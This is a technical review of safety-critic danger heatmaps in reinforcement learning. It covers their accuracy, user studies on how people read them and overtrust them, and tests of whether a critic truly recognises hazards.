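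After 30,000 random steps, the cost model identified 20–30% of the hazardous states, so the early heatmap marked at least 70% of them as safe. Gorbov and colleagues judge from the F1 curve that about 500,000 training steps are enough for competent performance.

The curve is a good addition to the heatmap, but its test data came from a robot moving at random. It probably stays near its starting point. If so, a high F1 is weak evidence that the network is accurate at the far end of the maze. F1 also measures only how well the network predicts whether a position has a cost now, so even a perfect score would show that it has learned the failure set without showing that it has learned the danger region around it.

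The colour scale also needs checking, because 1 means hazardous in the heatmap's caption, whereas the main text defines the cost model's output as the probability that a state is safe. Querying the model at one position right beside a wall would show which is correct.

### Neural and tabular safety critics

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection on the left, will be safe. They build it both as a neural network and as a table. Their city maps are grids, so the table needs one entry for each combination of cell, manoeuvre and whether it is school time, when pedestrians block some roads. The larger map has 43 by 43 cells, so its table has 14,792 entries.

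A table like this is a useful control for a neural heatmap. Every entry starts at 0.5 and changes only when the agent tries that manoeuvre in that cell, so an entry of exactly 0.5 usually means no data. A network fills the same cell with an estimate based on neighbouring cells. Where the table has plenty of data and the two disagree, the network is probably wrong. For a continuous task, one could build a coarse table by dividing the state space into cells, though each entry would then average over different states.

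Ascari and colleagues judge the accuracy of the neural heatmaps by comparing the dark areas with the known positions of pedestrians and a forbidden military zone. The areas match, but this comparison can't distinguish a risk of 0.3 from one of 0.5. The grid is small enough for an exact check. The researchers prove that applying their safety formula repeatedly gives the correct values after a limited number of sweeps, if one knows how the environment moves the agent.

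An exact check would be especially useful on the second map, where the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it chooses. An agent that has just moved up and now chooses left may go up again, possibly into a pedestrian. Because the critic receives the agent's position and whether it is school time, but not its previous move, its heatmap can at best show an average over the possible previous moves. A cell that looks fairly safe may be much riskier for an agent arriving from below.

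The agent's behaviour is indirect evidence that the heatmap is accurate. When the pretrained critic guided the choice of manoeuvres on this map, the agent had 99% fewer violations than one trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and it still learned a near-optimal route. An overcautious critic would also have reduced violations, but it would probably have blocked the way to the goal. This evidence covers only the routes the agent used, so the rest of the heatmap remains untested.

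## What people conclude from these pictures

Readers can draw a wrong conclusion even from a heatmap that closely matches the environment. Researchers have tested how people read several kinds of explanation of reinforcement learning agents, including glyphs, risk values and sets of example states. None of the experiments below used a plain danger heatmap, so their results apply only partly to heatmaps.

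### Finding weak regions

The Racetrack tool, which draws a symbol for the agent's choices at each position and velocity, comes closest to a heatmap. In a study by Groß and colleagues, 20 people who already knew about policies and neural network training used it for one to two hours. On multiple-choice questions about weak or dangerous regions, participants chose correct answers 84% of the time. They also compared copies of a policy from different stages of training. Given a list of candidate regions, they identified 80% of those where the policy had got worse. When they had to find such regions without a list, 95% of their answers were correct.

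The paper describes no control group, so we don't know how well the same people would have done if they had watched recorded runs instead. The 84% doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. Similarly, someone who named one bad region and overlooked three others may still have been counted as correct in the 95%.

Fifty-five percent of participants preferred the simplest glyph, which shows only the chosen action. Thirty percent, mostly the more experienced, preferred the glyph that shows all nine action values. The most popular glyph may not be good for finding danger, because it looks the same whether the chosen action is safe or the least bad of nine fatal ones.

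People did far worse in an experiment without answer options. For *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II and looked for errors in a display of its predictions. The display contained ten known errors, such as a forecast that the opponent would have two units of a type when it could have only one. Participants who searched in their own way found 8% of the errors on average.

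A second group had to finish one row of the display before starting another, and answered set questions about what was wrong, why, and what they would change. This group found 23% of the errors on average, about three times the first group's share. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio. They also reported twice as many problems as the first group, and 18% of these were real errors, compared with 12% for the first group.

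The 84% and 8% results came from different participants, displays and scoring, so the gap between them doesn't mean that glyphs work ten times better. But an engineer looking at a new heatmap has no list of options to choose from, so the multiple-choice result probably overestimates how many hazards that engineer would find.

### Would a reader notice a missing danger region?

Omitting a danger region from a heatmap is a more serious error than marking a safe area as dangerous. Someone may waste time investigating the safe area, but nobody has a reason to test a danger region that the heatmap doesn't show, and a supervisor gets no warning there. Readers can only catch the omission by noticing that the region is missing.

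Huang and colleagues tested something similar with the video game Pong. They showed people a policy's supposed critical states, as still images with the action the policy would take. The researchers made the sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. The 72 participants were divided among six conditions:

- a correct set
- a set with a critical state missing
- a set with a clearly spurious critical state
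- a set with a mildly spurious one
- a set in which the policy takes a wrong action
- no images, only the information that the policy wins 95% of its games

Seeing a wrong action lowered people's trust in the policy, their willingness to deploy it and their belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001 for each, compared with the correct set). A missing or spurious critical state had no significant effect on these ratings. Participants also said whether they would take control in six game positions. In the two critical positions, people who had seen a set with a missing or spurious state chose to take control somewhat more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

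This doesn't prove that people overlook absences. With about 12 people per condition, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Pong is so simple that people assumed the policy would also cope with situations they hadn't seen it handle.

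A heatmap might make it easier to notice a danger the critic has missed. A heatmap of the cliff maze has a cell for every place, so if the critic has missed a cliff, the reader can look at its position and see the wrong colour. Someone looking at a set of images has to think of a situation that isn't shown. But the heatmap only helps readers who know where the cliff is. Others may take the colour as evidence of safety, whereas a set of ten images gives no information about the places it leaves out.

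A direct test would be to remove a danger region from some heatmaps and compare how many readers notice with and without an outline of the known hazards. If 20% noticed without the outline and 50% with it, a study with about 40 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Choosing the safer agent

In their second study, Huang and colleagues used two policies trained on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640 steps, but it also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states, a one-minute recording or a set of random states.

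People who saw critical states were more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Critical states therefore helped people tell the policies apart, even though the two policies crashed at almost the same rate.

People who saw critical states were less willing than the other groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this extra trust as a benefit, but with the worse policy it could mean that a supervisor fails to intervene when necessary.

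The critical states came from each policy's driving, so they could not include hazards it never encountered. *Explaining robot policies* (2021) reports that showing people states the robot does not visit naturally is more effective if the environment differs from the one used in training. A heatmap includes such states by default, though the critic has the least data there.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people understood a safety critic's values. The 270 participants watched videos of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. Some participants then saw the critic's risk values and the expected reward at the riskiest moments. Others saw a graph summarising the policy, either with or without these values. The participants had to say what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why,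 and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Agent without a safety mechanism | Agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward values | 48% | 69% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with values | 60% | 77% |

Participants were worse at answering questions about the unsafe agents, for which a danger display matters most. Adding the values to the graph made no difference for those agents. Every group saw both the videos and an explanation, so the study doesn't show how many answers people would have got right from the videos alone.

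Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without. In eight of the nine groups, between 70% and 93% chose correctly. In the ninth group, which had seen only the values, 12 of 30 people (40%) chose correctly. If all 30 had guessed, 12 or fewer would have been right about 18% of the time. The safety mechanism in that comparison was the one that worked best in the researchers' tests, and the same 30 people had answered 74% of the questions about the protected agent correctly. Understanding what a risk value means evidently doesn't guarantee choosing the safer agent.

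### Confidence and overtrust

People are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trying to do. The four options were eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

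People answered correctly 53% of the time when they saw a video of a similar moment from the agent's training. A summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps gave 35%, and a description of its next action gave 29%. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the next action, gave the lowest score, 22.5%. Only the video led to clearly better results than guessing for every goal.

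A saliency map looks like a heatmap, but it colours parts of one image instead of a range of states. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. They most often answered that the agent trained to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that such maps fail when the features people think matter for a goal differ from the ones the network uses.

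The reward summary did better for one goal. About half the answers about the life-losing agent were correct, probably because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. This is mildly encouraging for maps of the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value, where the sign separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable.

Participants' ratings of how easy and understandable the explanations were did not correspond to how accurate the participants were either. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on such ratings. They recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation.

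Unlike the Racetrack study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compares people who received an explanation (37) with a control group who did not (33). One of its hypotheses is that explanations increase trust in the agent, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable, and the participants' task was to find the causes of its failures.

An explanation may raise trust regardless of its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of explanations as a sign that the AI was competent, and relied on it too much. That evidence doesn't come from reinforcement learning, but it fits Huang and colleagues' result, in which trust rose for both driving policies. A detailed heatmap could have the same effect.

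*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a single-session study cannot detect overtrust that grows over months of uneventful use. The machine may also change in that time. If worn brakes slow the car by 4 m/s² instead of 5, its stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 10 to 12.5 metres, but a heatmap made before the wear still shows the old boundary. Someone who has seen the car stop safely hundreds of times may not think to redraw the heatmap.

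### Making a missing region visible

One precaution is to write down the expected danger regions before looking at the heatmap, because a reader who has already seen it can easily explain away a gap or overlook a hazard it should show. For the braking car, the reader could mark the stopping distances for three or four speeds on blank axes.

*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for recording expectations. Its result concerns patterns that people wrongly believe they have found, so it doesn't show that recording expectations helps people notice missing patterns. Writing down predictions is also not enough by itself. In the StarCraft experiment, both groups wrote down what they expected the agent to do, but the group without a structured review found only 8% of the errors.

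The list of expectations should therefore become a review sheet that the reader works through one hazard at a time. In this invented example for the cliff maze, the map shows the risk of failure if the agent takes the worst action and then makes no further mistakes, with γ = 0.99.

| Place | Expected risk | Risk on the map | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the upper cliff | 0.99 | 0.97 | None |
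| Edge of the lower cliff | 0.99 | 0.10 along the left half | Test moves into that half |
| Gap | 0.99 | 0.35 | Count the recent falls in the training data |
| Top right corner | 0 | 0.60 | Check for early accidents and a lack of recent visits |

The known hazards should also appear on the heatmap, or on a second panel with the same axes. If the critic has missed the lower cliff, the cliff's outline will surround an area in the safe colour, which is much easier to spot than an unmarked gap. Where a reference boundary exists, the plot can also show false-safe cells in a separate colour. It is best to judge the heatmap without these marks first, because they can lead readers to check only the hazards someone has already thought of.

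One way to counter that is to require reviewers to name at least one place where the map might be wrong and test it before approving the agent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends questions like this, which force people to check an AI's output instead of accepting it.

Practice with faulty maps may help too. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes teaching people about a robot by showing them examples of poor behaviour and asking them to explain their beliefs about its policy. A trainer could similarly show people a correct heatmap and a copy with one danger region erased, then ask what an agent relying on the copy would do.

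The same method can measure how reliable a review is. Before a real review, a colleague erases danger regions from some of the maps and records where they were. If the reviewers find only six of ten erased regions, they are probably overlooking real gaps too.

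## Whether a heatmap shows that the agent understands danger

Some researchers treat a picture of critical states as evidence of what an agent has understood. Huang and colleagues argue that if a robot misses a critical state, or wrongly treats a state as critical, it has failed to learn something fundamental about its task. They would hesitate to trust a self-driving car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical, even if it has stopped at every light so far.

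Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues reason similarly about changes during training. They hold that a trustworthy agent should stay aware of what a wrong action would do, and that the cliff-maze agents whose heatmaps faded had unlearned this. They therefore prefer the agents whose heatmaps stayed bright, although both groups earned similar rewards.

Huang and colleagues leave open what to conclude about a policy that has the wrong critical states but performs very well in training. They suspect that such a policy does not truly understand the task and will fail in some situation outside its training. Their driving study offers slight support, because the policy that failed in a few simple traffic situations also had two critical states that were false alarms. However, that policy had less than a third as much training as the other, which could explain both problems.

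### The critic may not choose the actions

In many agents, the critic only helps train a separate network, the actor, which can then pick actions without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument rather than a second agent.

The actor and critic sometimes share their early layers, which gives the actor access to some of the critic's information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents with fully separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels each, and measured the information in each network's internal representation. Compared with a shared network, the separate critic held 35% more information about which level the agent was playing, and the separate actor held 20% less. The actor held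 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic held 48% less.

The actor and critic can require very different information. In one example, an agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects parts as they pass, and accepting a defective part ends the run early. The actor only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject to act perfectly, while the critic has to track how many parts are left to predict value perfectly. The number of parts left does not reveal whether the current part is defective, so an agent with only the critic's information could do no better than reject everything.

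The same can happen with the braking car. Suppose the actor brakes fully whenever the car is within 13 metres of the wall at 10 m/s. It can output the same action at 12 metres and 5 metres, because braking is right in both cases. Only the critic has to distinguish states where the car will stop in time from states where it will crash, so the actor's network may not represent the heatmap's 10-metre boundary at all.

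The critic still affects what the actor learns. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences which situations the agent visits during training. The separate actor held 37% more information about state values than the shared network. They attribute this to the situations the agent visited, which were more informative about value, rather than to the actor extracting that information better. An actor may therefore contain some information about danger, but a heatmap of the critic does not show how much.

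### Different heatmaps with the same behaviour

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q does use its critic. Even then, very different critics can produce the same behaviour. For each state, choose any positive number c(s) and any number f(s), and replace every action value by

Q′(s,a) = c(s)·Q(s,a) + f(s).

Multiplying the action values in each state by a positive number c(s) and adding a constant f(s) preserves the order of the actions, so the agent's choice in each state stays the same. But the state value becomes c(s)·V(s) + f(s), and the variance across actions is multiplied by c(s)². The table applies this to two places in the cliff maze.

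| Place | c | f | Values of the two better moves | Values of the two worse moves | V | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, original | 1 | 0 | 8.43 and 8.26 | −1 and −1 | 8.43 | 21.8 |
| Gap, rescaled | 0.01 | 0 | 0.084 and 0.083 | −0.01 and −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Open floor, original | 1 | 0 | 7.03 and 7.03 | 6.89 and 6.89 | 7.03 | 0.005 |
| Open floor, rescaled | 100 | −695 | 8 and 8 | −6 and −6 | 8 | 49 |

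The original heatmaps show the gap as a high-value area where mistakes matter a lot. The rescaled heatmaps show it as a low-value area where mistakes hardly matter, and they show the open floor as highly critical, even though the agent takes the same route in both cases.

The argument is weaker for agents that choose actions randomly, with probabilities that depend on the action values. If the probability of each action is proportional to e^Q, then f(s) cancels but c(s) does not. With the rescaled values, such an agent would choose almost evenly among the four moves in the gap and would soon fall. Huang and colleagues trained their driving policies with soft actor-critic, which produces policies of roughly this kind, so their critical states are more closely tied to behaviour than those of a Q-learning agent.

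Some training methods deliberately change the differences between action values. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents an update rule that generally lowers the values of suboptimal actions but preserves the set of optimal policies. This is meant to make the agent's choices less sensitive to estimation errors. A criticality map of an agent trained this way would tend to show larger values than one from ordinary Q-learning, but that would not mean the agent was more aware of danger.

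### Can a critic that fits the rewards vary this much?

One reply is that training constrains the critic's c and f. A fall gives a reward of −1, but the rescaled critic predicts −0.01, so the next fall would correct it. More generally, the Bellman equation says that each action value should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates the standard result that, for a given policy, only the true values satisfy this equation for every state and action. The rescaled heatmap is therefore wrong, and complete data would show this.

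The reply fails when the data are incomplete. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if relevant steps are missing, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation on the remaining data. In their simplest example, one state leads to another and there are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. If the data contain only the step between them, a critic with γ = 0.99 can value the first state at 99 and the second at 100 with no Bellman error on the data.

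In the cliff maze, falls are the steps most likely to be missing from the data, because the agent learns to avoid them. If the data contain no moves up or down from the gap, those moves can have any values below 8.43 and still fit the data, because Q-learning passes back only the highest value in each state. If both values are set to 8, the variance in the gap is 0.03 instead of 21.8.

A small training error does not show that a critic's values are accurate. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 1 in the Bellman equation is compatible with an average error in the values of about 0.5 to 100, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every value adds 100 to one side and 99 to the other, a difference of only 1. In experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but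 less accurate values than critics trained by repeated updates towards fixed targets.

Even an accurate value map depends on how the designer wrote the rewards. Suppose the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for the end of a run, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s) at the starting state. Every action value in that state therefore falls by Φ(s), which is the rescaling above with c = 1. The value map changes, but the criticality map and the best actions stay the same.

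In the cliff-maze study, a faded heatmap therefore does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Neither group of agents used the variance of Q to choose a move, so fading affects behaviour only if it is strong enough to change the ranking of the actions.

### Recognising a hazard or remembering a place

The cliff maze never changes, and the agent's state consists only of its coordinates. The critic can therefore learn that moving up or down is bad at certain coordinates without learning anything about cliffs in general. The heatmap would look the same if the critic did recognise cliffs.

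Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found signs of memorisation in an agent that plays Amidar, a video game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen seemed to influence the agent's choices almost as much as the player's position. The score has no effect on the enemies, but the game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route could use the score to choose its next move. When they changed only the displayed score, for example by resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random numbers, the agent tended to earn fewer points, usually because it died early.

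A critic may be more prone than an actor to learning information specific to its training levels. Garcin and colleagues explain that state values depend on everything still to come in a level, so predicting them well requires information about that particular level. They also prove an upper limit on how much performance can drop between training levels and new ones. This limit rises with the amount of level-specific information in the actor, and its formula does not include the critic's information. A policy could therefore still work in a new level where the critic's heatmap is wrong.

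Moving the hazards can show whether the agent recognises them or has memorised their locations, but only if it can observe where they are. In the original maze, the critic receives only coordinates, so its heatmap would stay the same if the cliffs moved. A fair test would include in the state the distance to the nearest cliff in each direction, train the agent on many layouts and keep others for testing.

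An intervention should also change as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant things. For instance, moving the gap 2 units closer to the goal shortens the remaining route by four steps, which by itself raises the gap's value. A cleaner test is to reflect the maze in the diagonal from start to goal. All distances to the goal stay the same, but the gap becomes a vertical passage in which moving left or right is fatal. A critic that recognises cliffs should give those two moves low values.

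Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, ran a similar test with a ball in a small maze. A block occupies one of seven cells, chosen at random. A world model, a network trained to predict what happens next, converts camera images and the ball's motion into a list of numbers called the latent state. A safety filter uses the latent state to accept or refuse each proposed action. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

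The filter that used the ordinary latent state failed to distinguish the scenes in all 600 pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, although the block was visible in the images. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of correctly separated pairs to 10%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reached 86%. Its training data included the block in all seven cells, so the result shows that it registers the block's position, but not that it would detect a block in a new position.

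### Information missing from the latent state

Mootz and colleagues also measured how much the latent states mix safe and hazardous cases. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the overlap, their term for the share of safe cases that fell into a cell with at least one hazardous case. The overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary latent state, 94–96% with safety labels added and 44–46% for the separate encoder. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe cases to avoid accepting any of the hazardous cases in the data.

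The exact figures depend on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary latent state and 37% for the separate encoder. The results also come from one environment and one world model.

This mixing can go unnoticed in an overall error rate. All the filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the researchers had calibrated them to, but the filter using the ordinary latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. A heatmap from that filter could match outcomes well on average and still leave out the block.

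In other cases, the observations lack the necessary information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C. The robot's ordinary controller kept the pan on the hotplate, so a safety filter had to prevent overheating. A filter with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but a filter with only the ordinary camera let the wax overheat in 17 of 20.

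The researchers measured how much the images revealed about safety by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the safety label from the encoder's output.

| Measure | Ordinary camera | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |

The probe's accuracy was 0.870, but its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe images, was only 0.626, and guessing gives 0.5. If 15% of the images were unsafe, for example, the probe would have recognised 97% of the safe images and only 28% of the unsafe ones. Normalised mutual information estimates the fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label that an image removes. It was about a fifth for the ordinary camera and about four fifths for the infrared camera.

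Kim and colleagues then trained another world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its normalised mutual information was only 0.15, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was, so it tended to act earlier than necessary and at inconsistent temperatures.

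The original camera-only filter also often intervened before the limit, but its recovery action usually left the pan on the hotplate. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how. A heatmap of state value is relevant only to whether the filter detects danger. Checking whether it has also learned how to respond requires plotting the values of the individual actions.

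A second task involved pouring from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Once a spill had happened, the probe identified it almost perfectly from ordinary images (normalised mutual information 0.962), but predicting spills was much harder. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, it did so only once. A heatmap of states that are already failures would have looked accurate for the camera-only model but been of little use as a warning.

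### Does the criticism of saliency maps apply?

Researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, to explain an agent's behaviour. Atrey and colleagues examined 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested some explanations themselves. In the game Breakout, strong highlighting around a tunnel in the bricks suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting changed, although the tunnel was still there. In Amidar, enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly when close to the player. Neither measurements over 1,000 frames nor an experiment in which the researchers moved the enemies supported this. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring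 hypotheses but do not explain an agent's behaviour.

Some of this criticism does not apply to danger heatmaps. Many saliency methods blur or mask parts of an image in ways that could never occur in the game, whereas a carefully made danger heatmap uses only states that could occur. Its colours are also predictions, so researchers can test them by running the agent from the same states.

The criticism does apply when someone concludes from a red border around the cliffs that the agent recognises cliffs. As with the tunnel, other mechanisms could produce the same picture. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should result. For the maze, one could claim that the agent has learned to detect cliffs and will therefore avoid a cliff in a new place, which a test could refute. Atrey and colleagues criticise a published claim that an agent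 noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, because it is unclear what evidence would count against that claim. The claim that an agent "understands danger" has the same weakness unless one specifies what understanding involves.

### What understanding could mean

One answer is that understanding is a reliable ability. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated it as a form of knowing how. Huang and colleagues come close to this view when they expect an agent with the wrong critical states to fail in unfamiliar situations. On this account, an agent that keeps crossing a gap safely understands the gap at least in a narrow sense, whatever its heatmap looks like. To show a broader understanding, the agent would have to cope with a push, an unfamiliar starting point or a different layout.

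Another answer is that understanding requires an internal model. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of the world that it can use to try out actions in advance. Kim and colleagues apply a related standard when they ask whether a latent state retains the information needed to reason about safety. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues' concern about awareness also fits this view, since an agent with a faded heatmap no longer represents how bad a fall would be. But a Q-value is a very limited model, because it can represent that moving up is bad without representing that the agent would land on a cliff.

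Understanding may also be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues. The measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Mootz and colleagues fit this view, although neither group was trying to define understanding.

Whether the wax filter trained to reconstruct infrared images understood danger depends on which account of understanding is used. It reliably prevented overheating, so by the ability standard it understood what to do, but by the internal-model standard it lacked the most important fact, the temperature. The graded view is the most useful here because it allows both statements. The filter had learned how to respond but was poor at judging when, and an engineer would fix that with a better sensor rather than more practice at lifting the pan.

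### Tests and the claims they support

| Test | Procedure | Claim supported by a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Retrain from several seeds and compare the maps, including maps from later in training | This training method regularly produces the pattern |
| Agreement with outcomes | Run the agent from held-out states and compare the results with the map | The critic predicts danger for this agent in this environment |
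| Transfer to moved hazards | Change the positions of hazards that the agent can observe | The critic recognises this kind of hazard across the layouts tested |
| Altered danger signal | Change the internal signal but leave the situation the same | The agent uses the signal when it chooses actions |

A reproducible heatmap can still be wrong, and a critic that has memorised the maze can pass the outcome test. The tester should report outcome-test results separately for each kind of hazard, because the ball-maze filter missed few hazards overall but many of those caused by the block. When the hazards move, the tester should check the policy as well as the heatmap, because either can adapt without the other.

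The altered-signal test is easiest when the agent uses the critic's output directly. Suppose a filter makes the car brake fully once its safety value falls to 3 metres. At 10 m/s and d metres from the wall, the correct value is d − 10, so the car starts braking at 13 metres. Adding 2 to the critic's output should delay braking until 11 metres, and adding 4 should delay it until 9 metres, which is too close for the car to stop in time.

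Kim and colleagues did something similar in the rice task, but changed the filter's threshold instead of the signal. Without an active filter, the robot poured as its controller proposed. With calibrated thresholds, the camera-only filter and the filter with touch sensing each stopped 86% of pours from a full bottle. But the camera-only filter also stopped 82% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the filter with touch sensing stopped 40%. The robot's behaviour depended on the danger signal in both cases, even though the camera-only signal was poor.

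For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the tester should lower only the preferred action's value, because changing all the values equally would not affect the choice.

If a separate actor chooses the actions, changing the critic after training doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the tester has to look for a danger signal inside the actor. The tester can train a linear probe to predict failure from one of the actor's layers, then shift that layer's activity in the direction the probe associates with greater risk. If the actor uses this information, the car should brake earlier, and a larger shift should make it brake earlier still. The tester also needs to try shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large disturbance might make the car brake.
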